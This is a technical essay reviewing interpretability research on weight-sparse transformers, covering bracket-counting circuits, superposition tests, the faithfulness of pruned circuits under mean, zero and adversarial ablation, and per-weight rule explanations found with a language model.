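Gao and colleagues describe the distractors as unmatched brackets. But none of the steps they traced subtracts anything for a closing bracket, so a complete list earlier in the file, such as `[1, 2]`, should raise the average as much as an unmatched bracket does. If such lists don't cause errors, some component outside the circuit must be correcting the count. Similarly, the two steps of the string circuit didn't explain why the signal stops when the string closes.

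The other attack, context dilution, makes a nested list very long. The number of brackets stays at 2 while n grows, so c falls. In the idealised case the head switches at c = 0.15. For a nested list, c stays above this up to 13 tokens, and for a flat list it is below this from 7 tokens on, so the circuit gets both right only from 7 to 13 tokens. A different threshold moves this range, but its upper end is always about twice its lower end, because a nested list has twice as many brackets as a flat one.

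The unpruned model does fail in this way. It predicts `]` on long nested lists, and the failures follow the activation of channel 1249. This is better evidence for the circuit than its performance on the task. Pruning selects nodes that keep the loss low on the task's prompts, whereas the explanation of the circuit correctly predicted an error in the whole model on inputs outside the task.

Layer 2's write to channel 1249 falls more slowly than k / n. Gao and colleagues tested lists of up to about 70 elements, and the write stayed between roughly 0.10 and 0.28. A pure average should fall much further over that range, because each number and each comma adds to n. In the models with attention sinks, every head has one, which would add a constant S to the denominator and give k / (n + S). Other code before the list would have a similar effect. Either would let the circuit handle a wider range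 of list lengths.

The dilution attack also works on dense models of similar ability, though Gao and colleagues give no success rates for them. The weakness is therefore probably not a side effect of weight sparsity. The dense models may not be averaging brackets, however. They may fail on long lists for another reason, perhaps because long lists in the training text are more often flat. Putting unrelated code before a short nested list would help separate the two explanations, because it dilutes the average without making the list longer.

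Dilution also means that the same channel value can correspond to different nesting depths. In the idealised case, c = 0.1 corresponds to a flat list after 10 tokens and a nested list after 20. Head 80 would need n to distinguish the two, but in the circuit as described it has no input that indicates n, and nothing like the flag in the invented circuit. The channel carries the density of open brackets in every context, so this is not context-dependent reuse. The model makes mistakes where density is a poor substitute for depth.

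### What layer 3 adds to channel 1249

Layer 3 also writes to channel 1249. Its head 85 computes essentially the same average as head 125, and another head copies what layer 2 wrote.

In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) explain why superposition across layers is plausible in a transformer. Because all layers add to one stream, two successive layers behave almost like parallel branches, and a network may compute a feature partly in one and partly in the other. In the dense model they studied, many features built up gradually over several layers. They noted that this fits cross-layer superposition, but that one layer might equally well produce a feature and the next amplify it. They thought analysing the circuits would be the best way to decide between these explanations.

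A feature may appear to involve several layers but depend mainly on one or two. *Crosscoders*, the method Lindsey and colleagues used, learn a single set of features for all layers together. *fmxcoders* (2026) reports that these features have weights spread evenly over the layers, but that one or two layers effectively determine whether a typical feature is active.

Gao and colleagues run their test on the network itself. Layer 2 writes a value u to channel 1249, and layer 3 writes a value v to the same channel. The two are highly correlated, both on the task and across the full range of training text. If layer 3 only amplifies u, then v is a multiple of u plus a constant, and replacing v with the best-fitting function of that form should not raise the loss. If layer 3 adds a feature of its own, the replacement removes that feature and the loss rises.

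Setting v to zero raised the loss on the training text by 4 × 10⁻³ nats per token, while replacing v with a linear function of u raised it by 7 × 10⁻⁴. Gao and colleagues call the second increase comparatively negligible and conclude that the channel is unlikely to be in cross-layer superposition.

They made a similar check at the other end of the circuit. The last MLP layer reads channel 1079. Removing the layer raises the task loss, unless the channel's value is scaled up to compensate. On the training text, a linear replacement for the MLP's outputs again recovered most of the loss.

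| | Cost of setting to zero (nats per token) | Cost of linear replacement (nats per token) | Share of cost that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3's write to channel 1249 | 4 × 10⁻³ | 7 × 10⁻⁴ | about 18% |
| Last MLP layer's outputs | 2.69 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ | about 22% |

Most of what layer 3 contributes to channel 1249 is therefore repetition. But about 18% of the effect on loss remains to be explained, and because the two losses are coarsely rounded, the true figure could be anywhere from 14% to 21%.

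The rise in loss may well be harmless, because it can occur even when the channel has only one meaning. Layer 3 might amplify large values of u more than small ones, in which case v carries the same feature but is not a linear function of u. Head 85 also makes its own estimate of the average, so u and v may have slightly different errors, and two estimates of one quantity are better than one. The replacement itself may also raise the loss by producing combinations of activations that never occur in the intact model.

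The remainder could also be a second feature that layer 3 writes to the channel in contexts that have little to do with lists. An average over all tokens would hardly show it. If the whole increase in average loss, 7 × 10⁻⁴ nats, came from 1 token in 1,000, the loss on those tokens would rise by 0.7 nats, which halves the probability of the correct token. If it came from 1 token in 100, the rise would be 0.07 nats.

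A component of a traced circuit can matter less to the overall loss than this remainder does. Setting the query of the string circuit's head 82 to zero raised the loss by 1.47 × 10⁻⁴ nats per token, about a fifth of the increase from linear replacement here. The comparison is rough because the two circuits come from different models.

Even a remainder of zero would not show that channel 1249 is monosemantic. If layer 2 wrote a + b and layer 3 wrote 2a + 2b, where a and b are unrelated features, layer 3 would be perfectly redundant, but the channel would still carry two features. The test can rule out cross-layer superposition, which requires the layers to divide features between them, but it doesn't show whether layer 2's own write has one meaning.

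Breaking down the remaining loss by token would be more informative than the average. If the loss is mostly on tokens inside lists, layer 3 is probably refining the bracket count; otherwise, a second feature becomes more likely. Fitting a curved function of u instead of a straight line would show how much of the remaining loss comes from uneven amplification. Outside researchers can run both checks because OpenAI released the model's weights in *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*.

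### What rescaling can hide

Gao and colleagues judged layer 3 redundant, so they removed it from the circuit and scaled up layer 2's write to make up for the loss. The scaling is necessary because head 80 compares the channel with a fixed threshold, and half of the signal may not reach it. Pruning can't do this by itself because it only switches nodes on or off and, apart from an adjustment to the final output, can't scale up one node to replace two.

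Their warning that rescaling can hide superposition applies here. Suppose layer 2 writes u = a and layer 3 writes v = 2a + b, where a is the bracket density and b is a feature that never occurs in the task's prompts. On the task, v is exactly 2u, so deleting v and multiplying u by 3 reproduces the channel perfectly. The task loss doesn't change, but the circuit looks simpler than the network because it no longer contains b.

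A high correlation over the whole training text doesn't rule this out. If b is independent of a and varies a fifth as much, u and v have a correlation of 0.995. Gao and colleagues therefore had good reason to measure the loss on the training text as well, because deleting b would raise it. Their result limits how much such a feature can matter on average, but it doesn't exclude one.

The simplified circuit has only 7 nodes and 4 edges. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues left out 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 neurons in the last MLP layer, which they judged redundant. These omitted parts have another 1,217 edges, about four fifths of the total of 1,500.

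The six channels alone have 283 edges, about 47 each, compared with about 10 per component in the string circuit and 14 in the variable circuit. Gao and colleagues think it would be difficult to trace this circuit without prompts from the task. Someone who started from the weights couldn't tell which few edges matter for lists. Many of the others may carry the same bracket count for other purposes, such as indentation or choosing between a comma and a new line, and some may serve an unrelated use of the channels. The task's prompts make the circuit readable by holding everything else constant, so they can't show which of these is the case.

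### Several levels on one channel

The node with three levels, for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list, belongs to the bracket circuit. With two levels a node can answer one yes-or-no question, and with three it can answer two. Write the levels as c = 0, 1 and 2. Then

- ReLU(c − 1) is 1 inside a nested list and 0 otherwise
- ReLU(c) − ReLU(c − 1) is 1 inside any list and 0 otherwise

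Two features, "inside a list" and "inside a nested list", share one channel, and a fixed decoder recovers both exactly. No flag is necessary, because the combination that would cause confusion, nested but not in a list, can't occur. Under the definition of Shi and colleagues this arguably counts as superposition, since the two directions coincide and one decoder reads out both features. It's more natural to say that the channel carries one feature, depth, with three values, because the levels are ordered and a single description covers all of them. A reader would have much less trouble with this channel than with one that means "nested list" at one level and "inside a comment" at another.

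Head 80 distinguishes only the highest of the three levels from the other two, treating flat lists and text outside lists alike. If the model uses the difference between those two, it must do so in some component outside the traced circuit.

A circuit is also harder to verify when different activation levels of a channel have different meanings. Causal scrubbing, a stricter test of faithfulness than mean ablation, requires that any two activations with the same claimed meaning be interchangeable without harming performance. Gao and colleagues report that their circuits meet this requirement on some tasks but far from all. If channel 1249's value means "nested list", the values from a short nested list and a very long one should be interchangeable. They aren't, because dilution makes the long list's value produce `]`.

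The experiment with two-valued step functions measures how much the circuits depend on such magnitudes. To find starting values for each node, Gao and colleagues tried cut-offs a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way between the smallest and largest activations, averaged the activations on each side, and kept the choice that did the least harm. During training, they gradually sharpened a smooth curve into the step.

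All circuits began with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token. When each node was limited to two values, the average loss rose to between roughly 0.25 and 0.50, depending on the model, or probabilities of about 78% to 61%. Guessing between the two continuations would give a loss of 0.69. So the on-off pattern carries much of the information the circuits need, though a substantial part is in the magnitudes.

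The models in this experiment had between 0.9 and 14.8 million nonzero weights, out of totals between 7.4 and 475.1 million. At a fixed total size, a tighter limit on nonzero weights gave smaller circuits but features that were generally harder to reduce to on or off. We would expect this if the limit moves complexity from the connections into the values they carry.

The other half of the experiment complicates this explanation, because when Gao and colleagues enlarged the model and kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, the features generally became easier to reduce to two values. If the number of layers stays the same, going from 7.4 to 475.1 million total weights makes a model about 8 times as wide, so each unit has about an eighth as many connections. If a shortage of connections per unit were the cause, the features should have become harder to reduce. The size of the whole budget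 may matter instead. More nonzero weights and more units both gave more binary features, and both also make a model more capable, so weaker models may have less clean features.

Circuit size is another complication. All the circuits perform the task equally well before the step functions go in, so each node in a smaller circuit does a larger share of the computation. Distorting every node may therefore hurt performance more in a smaller circuit, even if each node carries only one feature. But a smaller circuit also has fewer nodes to distort, and it's unclear which effect is stronger.

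Gao and colleagues call the results very noisy and describe only a general trend. I read the experiment as weak support for the idea that a tighter weight limit moves information into magnitudes, and as no evidence that it moves superposition there. A node can fail to reduce to two values because it carries several features, or because it carries one feature with many values, like the key channels that grow steadily through a text. The bracket channel is also of this second kind, since its magnitude carries a single quantity. It causes trouble because that quantity shrinks in a longer text.

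## Gender and question circuits: nodes that change meaning after pruning

The bracket circuit correctly predicted mistakes that the whole model makes, which is a demanding test. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the main experiments of Gao and colleagues on new models and found circuits that fail tests of this kind. Some nodes have different meanings in the pruned circuit and the whole model. These nodes may carry several features, or pruning may have produced a circuit that the model doesn't use.

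### Three tasks from simple stories

Drori trained four two-layer transformers on a dataset of simple stories. One was dense, with 128 residual channels. The other three were sparse, with between 1,024 and 4,096 channels. In the narrowest sparse model, 1 weight in 64 was nonzero, compared with 1 in 500 in the widest. The models had between 0.5 and 1.4 million nonzero weights, so comparisons of their circuit sizes are rough.

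In the pronoun task, the model should continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" and "when mia was at the park," with "she". The second task simplifies indirect object identification, a standard test of whether a model can identify who receives an action. After "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the model should prefer "him" to "her", so it needs the gender of the name mentioned first. In the third task, the model ends a sentence with a question mark or a full stop, as in "why do you want that key?" and "that is why I want the key."

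On the two gender tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss, as in the original experiments. For question marks, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the reduction was less than on the gender tasks.

The circuits also looked readable. In the question circuit, an attention head adds a positive value for question words such as "why" and "do" and a negative value for pronouns, and it attends more to earlier tokens. Suppose the earlier of two words gets a share of 0.6 and the later one 0.4, and the values are +1 and −1. Then "do you" gives 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and "you do" gives −0.2, so a positive result indicates a question. Drori suspects that this explanation is incomplete, because the keys only roughly decrease with position.

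The original method replaced deleted nodes with their average, but Drori replaced them with zero, which affects all the results below. Drori chose zero because it usually gave much smaller circuits. The pronoun task needed about 10 nodes with zero ablation and about 100 with mean ablation. A commenter on Drori's post reported that their team's experiments had generally shown the opposite, so the effect may depend on the models or tasks.

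### Three nodes before and after pruning

Drori compared nodes in the pruned circuit with the same nodes in the whole model and gave three examples in which their activations don't match.

| Node | In the pruned circuit | In the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, node 1651 (indirect-object task) | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| Layer 1, attention output 244 (indirect-object task) | At the last token, positive if the first name is female and negative if it is male | At the last token, does not depend on the first name |
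| Layer 1, MLP output 1455 (question task) | Negative on questions, about zero elsewhere | At the last token, does not predict whether the sentence was a question |

Pruning doesn't change the weights between surviving nodes. But a node's activation depends on the sum of its inputs, so it changes when some of them are removed. Drori doesn't say which inputs pruning removed in these cases, but simple examples can reproduce all three changes.

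Suppose node 1651 computes x = p − f, where p is 1 on every name and f is 1 only on female names. In the whole model, x is 1 on male names and 0 on female names. If pruning deletes p, then x = −f, which is 0 on male names and −1 on female names. In both versions, the node is close to zero on other tokens, as Drori observed. Pruning lowers its value on every name by 1 but leaves the difference between male and female names unchanged, so the node carries the same information about gender. Since every prompt in the task has the same number of names, a constant elsewhere in the circuit can make up for the shift.

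Node 244 changes more after pruning. If one input adds 1 when the first name is female and subtracts 1 when it is male, and another does the opposite, they cancel in the whole model. Deleting the second input leaves a signal for gender. The change may also come from the attention pattern. The head may attend mostly to other tokens in the whole model, and if pruning deletes the queries and keys responsible, the first name gets a larger share of the attention. In the indirect-object circuit that Drori describes, the remaining keys favour early tokens, and the first name is the second word of the prompt.

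An MLP output such as node 1455 adds up the contributions of many neurons. Suppose that one neuron indicates whether the sentence is a question, and that the combined contribution of the others has ten times the standard deviation for unrelated reasons. The question then accounts for about 1% of the output's variance before pruning, and all of it after pruning deletes the other neurons. Drori concludes that this node can't be helping the whole model choose the right punctuation. That follows if the node has no question signal, but a weak signal could still help, because the model adds up many channels to score each token and the unrelated variation in different channels may cancel out.

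### Small circuits for a task the model never learned

To see how much the search itself contributes, Drori changed the pronoun task so that the correct answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The correct continuation of "when rita went to the woods," was thus a second "when". A circuit of about 30 nodes reached a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of more than 95% for the correct token. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes to reach a similar loss. Drori finds this difference somewhat reassuring but still considers 30 nodes worryingly few.

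The search covers more than 10⁹⁶ possible circuits of 30 nodes, because a two-layer model with 1,024 channels and four times as many neurons has more than 20,000 nodes. The nonsense task requires only the model's existing distinction between male and female names and some connections that happen to favour the required words. Earlier work, which Drori cites, found masks that let networks with random weights perform well on vision tasks.

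Pruning can also remove an important part of what the whole model does. In one pronoun circuit, all the attention nodes belong to a single head, which in the whole model attends strongly from the last token to the name. Without the head's queries or keys, the circuit attends equally to every token. It still gives the right answer because the remaining value channels are active almost only on names. The idealised string circuit had the same property. In a story with one male and one female character, however, the two names' contributions would cancel out in an equal average, and the model would need the attention pattern to select the right name.

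The most direct test compares how the circuit and the whole model behave on new prompts. Drori pruned the model on the indirect-object task using only prompts in which the two names have opposite genders. On these prompts, a circuit gets the same answer whether it uses the first name's gender or the opposite of the second name's. When both names have the same gender, only the first rule works.

Drori pruned the 3,072-channel model 100 times, with different random starting points and data orders, and kept the 77 circuits with a loss below 0.15. The whole model gives the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.89 for opposite-gender names and 0.81 for same-gender names, so it must rely mainly on the first name. But many of the 77 circuits give the correct pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender prompts, because they use only the second name. The rule a circuit uses depends on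 the random seed.

A rough calculation suggests that the wrong rule may be a small part of what the whole model does. Suppose the first name adds a to the log-odds of the correct pronoun, and the second adds b when the genders differ and −b when they match. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.81 correspond to log-odds of 2.09 and 1.45, so a = 1.77 and b = 0.32. A circuit that kept only the second name's contribution would then have to amplify it nearly sixfold to reach a loss of 0.15. However, the gap between 0.89 and 0.81 may have other causes, such as same-gender prompts being harder in general.

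Layer normalisation can supply such amplification. Before a component receives the residual stream, the model divides the stream by its typical size at that position. Suppose this size is 10 and the part favouring the correct token is also 10, so the component receives a value of 1. If pruning shrinks both numbers to 1, the component still receives 1. A few nodes can then have the same effect as many. If the model still divided by the original size of 10, the component would receive only 0.1. When Drori kept the sizes from the whole model, the circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss.

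Freezing the normalisation made the 3,072-channel model's circuits generalise better to same-gender prompts but made the 1,024-channel model's circuits generalise worse. Drori found this surprising and warned that the hyperparameters may have happened to suit one model and not the other, because all 100 runs in each case used the same tuned values. Normalisation therefore explains part of why the circuits are so small, but freezing it doesn't reliably make them faithful.

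### Invented circuits or nodes with several functions

These results could mean that pruning creates circuits the whole model does not use. They could also mean that nodes have several functions in the whole model and that a pruned circuit shows only one of them. Both explanations could apply to the same circuit.

The nonsense task is the clearest evidence that the search can invent a circuit. The model had no reason to learn that rule, so the search must have built the circuit from nodes that normally do something else. The success of masks on random weights also supports this, because untrained nodes have no functions to discover. The missing attention pattern shows that a circuit can leave out an important step, but not that any node has more than one function.

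Nodes 244 and 1455 seem unlikely to have several functions, despite first appearances. If carrying the first name's gender were one of node 244's functions, the signal should appear in the whole model on the task's own prompts, where it would be useful, but it doesn't. The same objection applies to node 1455. That node also belongs to the last MLP, so only the final normalisation and the output matrix read it. The output matrix uses the same weights in every context, which leaves little room for a separate flag to change how the model reads the node. Node 1651 is easier to reconcile with several functions, since the deleted inputs may have signalled to later components both that a token is a name and which gender it has.

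Both explanations may be partly true of the circuits that follow the second name. If the whole model uses that name a little, the connection left after pruning is real, but the circuit greatly exaggerates its importance and so misrepresents how the model solves the task.

None of these observations alone shows context-dependent reuse. Drori compares the same node in a pruned and an unpruned network, whereas reuse means that a node carries different features on different inputs within one network. To demonstrate reuse, someone would have to find two contexts in which the node carries different features in the unpruned model, then show that the components reading the node also read a signal that distinguishes the contexts. A node whose activations change after pruning is a reasonable place to start, but the change has simpler explanations, such as two inputs that cancel.

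### Mean ablation and causal scrubbing

Drori concludes only that the pruning algorithm is flawed, and says the results have little bearing on whether weight-sparse training is promising. A sparse model's weights are just as sparse whether or not a circuit describes them well. However, Gao and colleagues use the same kind of pruning to measure how interpretable their models are. Drori therefore suggests finding a good measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning method to satisfy it, and checking whether weight-sparse models still have smaller circuits.

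A flaw that shrank all circuits by the same factor wouldn't affect the comparison between sparse and dense models. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) shows that the factor can differ between the two. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights from image classifiers after ordinary training and looked for the circuits behind 100 image classes. To prevent the amplification that Drori described, Zhang never let the normalisation divide by less than it did in the whole model. Zhang also searched for circuits that reproduced the model's decisions, including its mistakes, rather than the correct labels.

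With these precautions, a circuit took up 15.0% of the nodes in the dense model and between 15.6% and 15.9% in the sparse ones. Without the limit on normalisation, agreement between circuits and their models fell from 0.78 to 0.63 for the dense model, but only from 0.74 to 0.70 for one of the sparsest, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A comparison without the limit would therefore make the sparsest models' circuits look smaller. These findings don't refute the original result, because these networks learned their computations while dense. Zhang suggests that training with sparse weights can organise the computation differently, and proposes testing this by training the same architecture that way.

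Gao and colleagues had discussed the limits of their method before Drori's experiments. They compare it with causal scrubbing, which has two requirements. Values with the same claimed meaning must be interchangeable, and the model must still work when a node that supposedly doesn't matter is set to any value it takes on the training text. Mean ablation tests only the node's average value. In Gao and colleagues' early experiments, the second requirement alone was much harder to meet than the mean ablation test.

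Mean ablation can hide a circuit's dependence on nodes outside it. For example, suppose a node outside the circuit is 0 on half of the training text and 2 on the other half, and the circuit works only if this node is close to 1. Mean ablation sets the node to 1, a value it never takes in the whole model, and the circuit passes. If the node's values are drawn from the training text instead, the circuit fails every time.

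Gao and colleagues argue that mean ablation is still a reasonable test. They say unnatural activations matter only if the circuit depends on the deleted nodes, and even then should harm performance much more often than they help. That is plausible for a circuit chosen in advance, but the search covers a vast number of circuits and keeps those that perform well, so it can favour the rare circuits in which unnatural activations help. The nonsense task shows that this can happen with zero ablation. It is less clear how often it happens with mean ablation, and Drori thinks in hindsight that mean ablation may have given more faithful circuits.

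Their other safeguard is to delete only the circuit and see whether the whole model fails. This should catch circuits that follow the second name, because removing that name's contribution would, on the rough estimate above, lower the probability of the correct pronoun only from 0.89 to about 0.85. Drori ran a related test, measuring how much the task loss rose when each node was deleted from the whole model and then checking how many of the 20 or so most important nodes were in the circuit. All the circuits scored poorly. But many of the missing nodes had dense activations without a clear meaning, and Drori suspects that they only keep the other activations in a normal range, so they may matter to the model without being part of how it solves the task.

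The safeguard can also wrongly reject a circuit that is part of the real computation, when the model has other ways to reach the same answer. *Sparse Transformer* tests circuits of 20 neurons on 16 prompts, in a model with sparse activations. The circuit alone reached at least 95% of the original probability of the correct word in 14 cases. Deleting the circuit reduced that probability at least fivefold in only 11, so other neurons evidently support the same word for some prompts.

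### Random and adversarial ablation

A commenter on Drori's post who works on decomposing the weights of dense models had seen similar problems. They proposed a stricter test that deletes random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, or uses an optimiser to search for the most damaging subset. Deleting all the outside nodes at once checks only one combination. If two of them contribute +5 and −5 to the score of the correct token, deleting both leaves the score unchanged, but deleting only the first lowers it by 5.

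The commenter expected this to make freezing the normalisation unnecessary. But the adversary needs limits, because otherwise it might exploit random noise and break even a faithful circuit. One solution is to make it choose a single set of deletions for a whole batch of prompts.

In an earlier paper, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the prompts on which the outputs of three published circuits differed most from those of the full model. They replaced the deleted activations with values from other inputs, which is closer to causal scrubbing than replacing them with an average. On the worst prompts, the circuits for indirect object identification and for Python docstrings failed to behave like the full model.

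In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied the proposal to deletions. They decomposed a dense language model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces of its weight matrices, which they call subcomponents. In one of their examples, "The princess lost her crown", the whole model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for a circuit for this prediction in two ways. The ordinary search, which removed all the other subcomponents, kept 6. The stricter search, which also trained against random and adversarial removals, kept 150.

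| Treatment of the subcomponents outside the circuit | Probability of "her" with 6 subcomponents | Probability of "her" with 150 subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all of them | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Remove them to random degrees | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Let an adversary choose what to remove | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The small circuit has one path that carries the information that "princess" is female and another that detects the verb "lost". These are also the two most important paths in the large circuit. The small circuit also predicts "her" after "The lady lost". But Bushnaq and colleagues point out that its six subcomponents don't suppress the paths that favour other words, so they are far from a full account of how the model makes the prediction. One of the six also appears to be polysemantic, since it is active on female names and related words but also in other contexts, perhaps scientific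 ones.

Random removals did not expose the problem, because the small circuit did even better under them than under complete removal. Using them in the search didn't help much either, since the resulting circuit of 14 subcomponents still fell below a probability of 0.0005 against an adversary. At least in this example, the adversarial test is much stronger than the random one. Even the large circuit is incomplete, because its probability falls below that of the whole model.

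A second example, in which the model has to close an angle bracket, supports the adversarial test with a result obtained without an adversary. Bushnaq and colleagues removed the circuit's attention outputs in the second of the model's four layers. In the whole model, the probability of the closing bracket fell from 0.547 to 0.015. In the circuit, it stayed at about 1 when they also removed everything outside the circuit, but fell to 0.021 when an adversary chose what to remove outside it. Only the adversarial test matched the whole-model result in showing that these outputs matter.

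Nobody seems to have published the same test on circuits from a weight-sparse model, though it would help separate the explanations of Drori's results. If the circuits for the real pronoun task needed only a few more nodes to withstand an adversary, while those for the nonsense task needed vastly more, then the original numbers would greatly overstate how much of a circuit is an artifact of the search. If circuits grew as much as in the princess example, from 6 parts to 150, they would probably include many of the inputs that pruning had removed from nodes such as 1651 and 244, which would show what else those nodes respond to.

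## Testing single weights over the whole range of text

Even a faithful circuit describes its units only on the prompts of one task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim instead take one nonzero weight at a time and look for a short rule that covers all the text on which the weight makes a difference. If a weight does unrelated jobs in different contexts, such a rule should be hard to find, so the test is directly relevant to reuse.

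A weight suits this question because its value is the same on every input. According to *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, weights are the most natural global parts of a network, since each one describes the direct effect of one unit on another wherever it appears. However, the number that passes through the weight varies and may stand for one feature in one text and a different feature in another.

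In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq and colleagues used learned subcomponents because neurons, attention heads and layers don't always correspond to single computations. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim agree that dense models may need learned subcomponents, but consider a sparse model's raw weights usable as they are. Using raw weights also avoids the concern that learned subcomponents reflect the method that found them rather than the model.

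### From a weight to a rule

*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) quotes the project's early aim of writing a regular expression or a Python function that correctly predicts when a given weight matters.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim first run the model twice on the same text, once intact and once with the weight set to zero. At each token, they compare the two next-token predictions using the KL divergence, which is 0 if two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ. They rank the tokens by KL divergence and keep the top ones, which together account for 90% of the total.

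A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then receives these tokens with up to eight tokens of context on each side. It writes a one-line description and a Python function that returns true or false at any position in a text. Because a single attempt is unreliable, the researchers collect 100 candidate functions for each weight.

To test a candidate function, they remove the weight everywhere except at the tokens where the function returns true, and measure how much of the original performance comes back. They also test keeping the weight only where the function returns false. The candidate with the best score becomes the weight's rule.

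The rule for one weight in Gao and colleagues' Python model is that the current token is `import` or `from`. Removing the weight raises the loss by 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ nats per token. Restoring it only at those two tokens undoes the whole increase, and restoring it everywhere else undoes none of it.

### Recovery, inverse and score

Let CE₀ be the loss of the intact model and ΔCE the increase when the weight is zero everywhere. Let CE_f be the loss when the weight works only where the rule f holds, and CE_¬f the loss when it works only where f does not hold. Then

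- recovery = 1 − (CE_f − CE₀) / ΔCE
- inverse = 1 − (CE_¬f − CE₀) / ΔCE
- score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

Suppose removing a weight adds 10 nats to the total loss on a text, 9 at numbers and 1 elsewhere, and the rule being tested is "the current token is a number". If the weight is restored only at numbers, 1 nat of extra loss remains, so recovery is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. If it is restored everywhere else instead, 9 nats remain, so the inverse is 1 − 9/10 = 0.1. The score is 0.9.

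A weight passes if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and holds on no more than half of all tokens. Without the 50% cap, a rule that is always true would pass every time, with a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0. A rule that picks tokens at random recovers a share of the effect about equal to the share of tokens it picks, so under the cap it scores about 0.5 at most.

In the example, recovery and inverse add up to 1, as they always do when the weight's effect at one token doesn't depend on whether the weight is working at another. Attention in later layers can make the sum differ from 1, but apparently not by much, since it is between 0.98 and 1.06 in seven of the published examples. The inverse therefore adds little information beyond the recovery. In practice, the score is the share of the weight's net effect that falls on the tokens the rule selects.

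Recovery can exceed 1 or fall below 0 because ΔCE is a net effect. The KL divergence counts every change in the predictions, whereas the loss distinguishes changes that help from changes that hurt. Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss by 30 nats in one context and lowers it by 20 in another, so that ΔCE is 10. A rule for the first context then has a recovery of 3, and a rule for the second has a recovery of −2. One weight in the sparse story model has a rule for the word "as" with a recovery of 1.22 and an inverse of −0.22, which means that the weight makes predictions at other words slightly worse.

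A weight can also pass the threshold while having a second role. For example, if 80% of a weight's effect falls on numbers and 20% on closing brackets, the rule for numbers scores 0.8, which is enough to pass.

### How many weights pass

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled nonzero weights from the MLP layers of four models: the Python model, the two story models from Drori's *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (one sparse, with about 98% zeros, and one dense), and Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on general text. Drori's doubts about pruning apply less here, because the test removes one weight at a time and leaves the rest of the model in place.

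A rule may fit only the text from which the language model wrote it. To check for this, the researchers cut each body of text into 12 slices. They used one slice to write and select the rules, a second to test them, and the other ten to test them again. A weight counts as robust if its average score over those ten slices is at least 0.75 and clearly above what a weight without a real rule would get.

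| Model | Same text (%) | One new slice (%) | Robust over ten slices (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python model, sparse | 37.3 ± 3.9 | 35.3 ± 3.9 | 15.0 ± 1.7 |
| Story model, sparse | 21.4 ± 1.5 | 17.2 ± 1.4 | 9.6 ± 1.1 |
| Story model, dense | 13.2 ± 1.4 | 9.0 ± 1.2 | 1.5 ± 0.6 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 ± 0.9 | 5.0 ± 0.6 | 0.4 ± 0.3 |

The two story models are the fairest comparison because they learned from the same text. The sparse model's rate is about twice the dense model's on one new slice, and about six times as high on the robust measure. There is no dense model trained on the same Python code, so the Python model's lead over the sparse story model may be partly due to the language. Code is full of fixed words such as `import`, which suit short rules.

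Two abstracts of the work give other figures. The ICML abstract, titled *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives rates on one new slice of 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones. The longer paper's abstract gives 12 to 31% for sparse models without naming a measure, and no column of the table has that range. That range may refer to weights with large effects, since the paper elsewhere gives 20 to 30% for those weights in sparse models and 0 to 3% in dense ones.

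The robust rate is the safest of these figures to rely on. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim estimate that 85 to 90% of the differences in score between a sparse model's weights persist when the text changes. For Pythia-70m they estimate 47%, so about half of the differences in score between its weights are due to chance.

The drop from 35.3% to 15.0% in the Python model is nevertheless hard to reconcile with such stable scores. If scores hardly depend on the slice, most weights that pass on one slice should also pass on the average of ten. The two rates may not come from the same weights. If the errors in the table are ordinary sampling errors, the first rate comes from about 150 weights and the second from about 440. But a 20-point difference is too large for sampling error alone, and the paper doesn't explain it.

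The absolute rates also depend on which language model writes the rules. When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim repeated the work on the same weights with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-4o, the rates differed by up to about 30 percentage points, and stronger language models found rules for more weights. The order of the four models being tested stayed the same, as it did at other thresholds. The test is therefore much better evidence for the comparison between sparse and dense models than for any one percentage.

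The paper also concludes that the great majority of a sparse model's parameters have explanations. This is true mainly because it counts the zero weights as explained. If 99% of a model's weights are zero and 15% of the rest have explanations, the nonzero weights add 0.15 percentage points to the explained share.

### A number neuron with nine inputs

Neuron 1863 in the Python model is active mostly on numbers, so "detects digits" would be a reasonable label for it. It has nine nonzero input weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim looked for a rule for each weight and found that some matter on single-digit numbers, some on two-digit numbers and some on three-digit numbers, while others have more general rules. A few of the nine have effects below 10⁻⁵ nats per token, which is too small for reliable scores.

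The neuron computes GELU(w₁c₁ + … + w₉c₉ + b), where c₁ to c₉ are the residual channels it reads, b is a bias and GELU is a smooth version of ReLU. The label describes the neuron's output and each rule describes one term of the sum, so a rule can easily differ from the label. For example, `7` and `200` are separate tokens with separate embeddings in this model's vocabulary, so a neuron that responds to all numbers needs inputs for different kinds of number.

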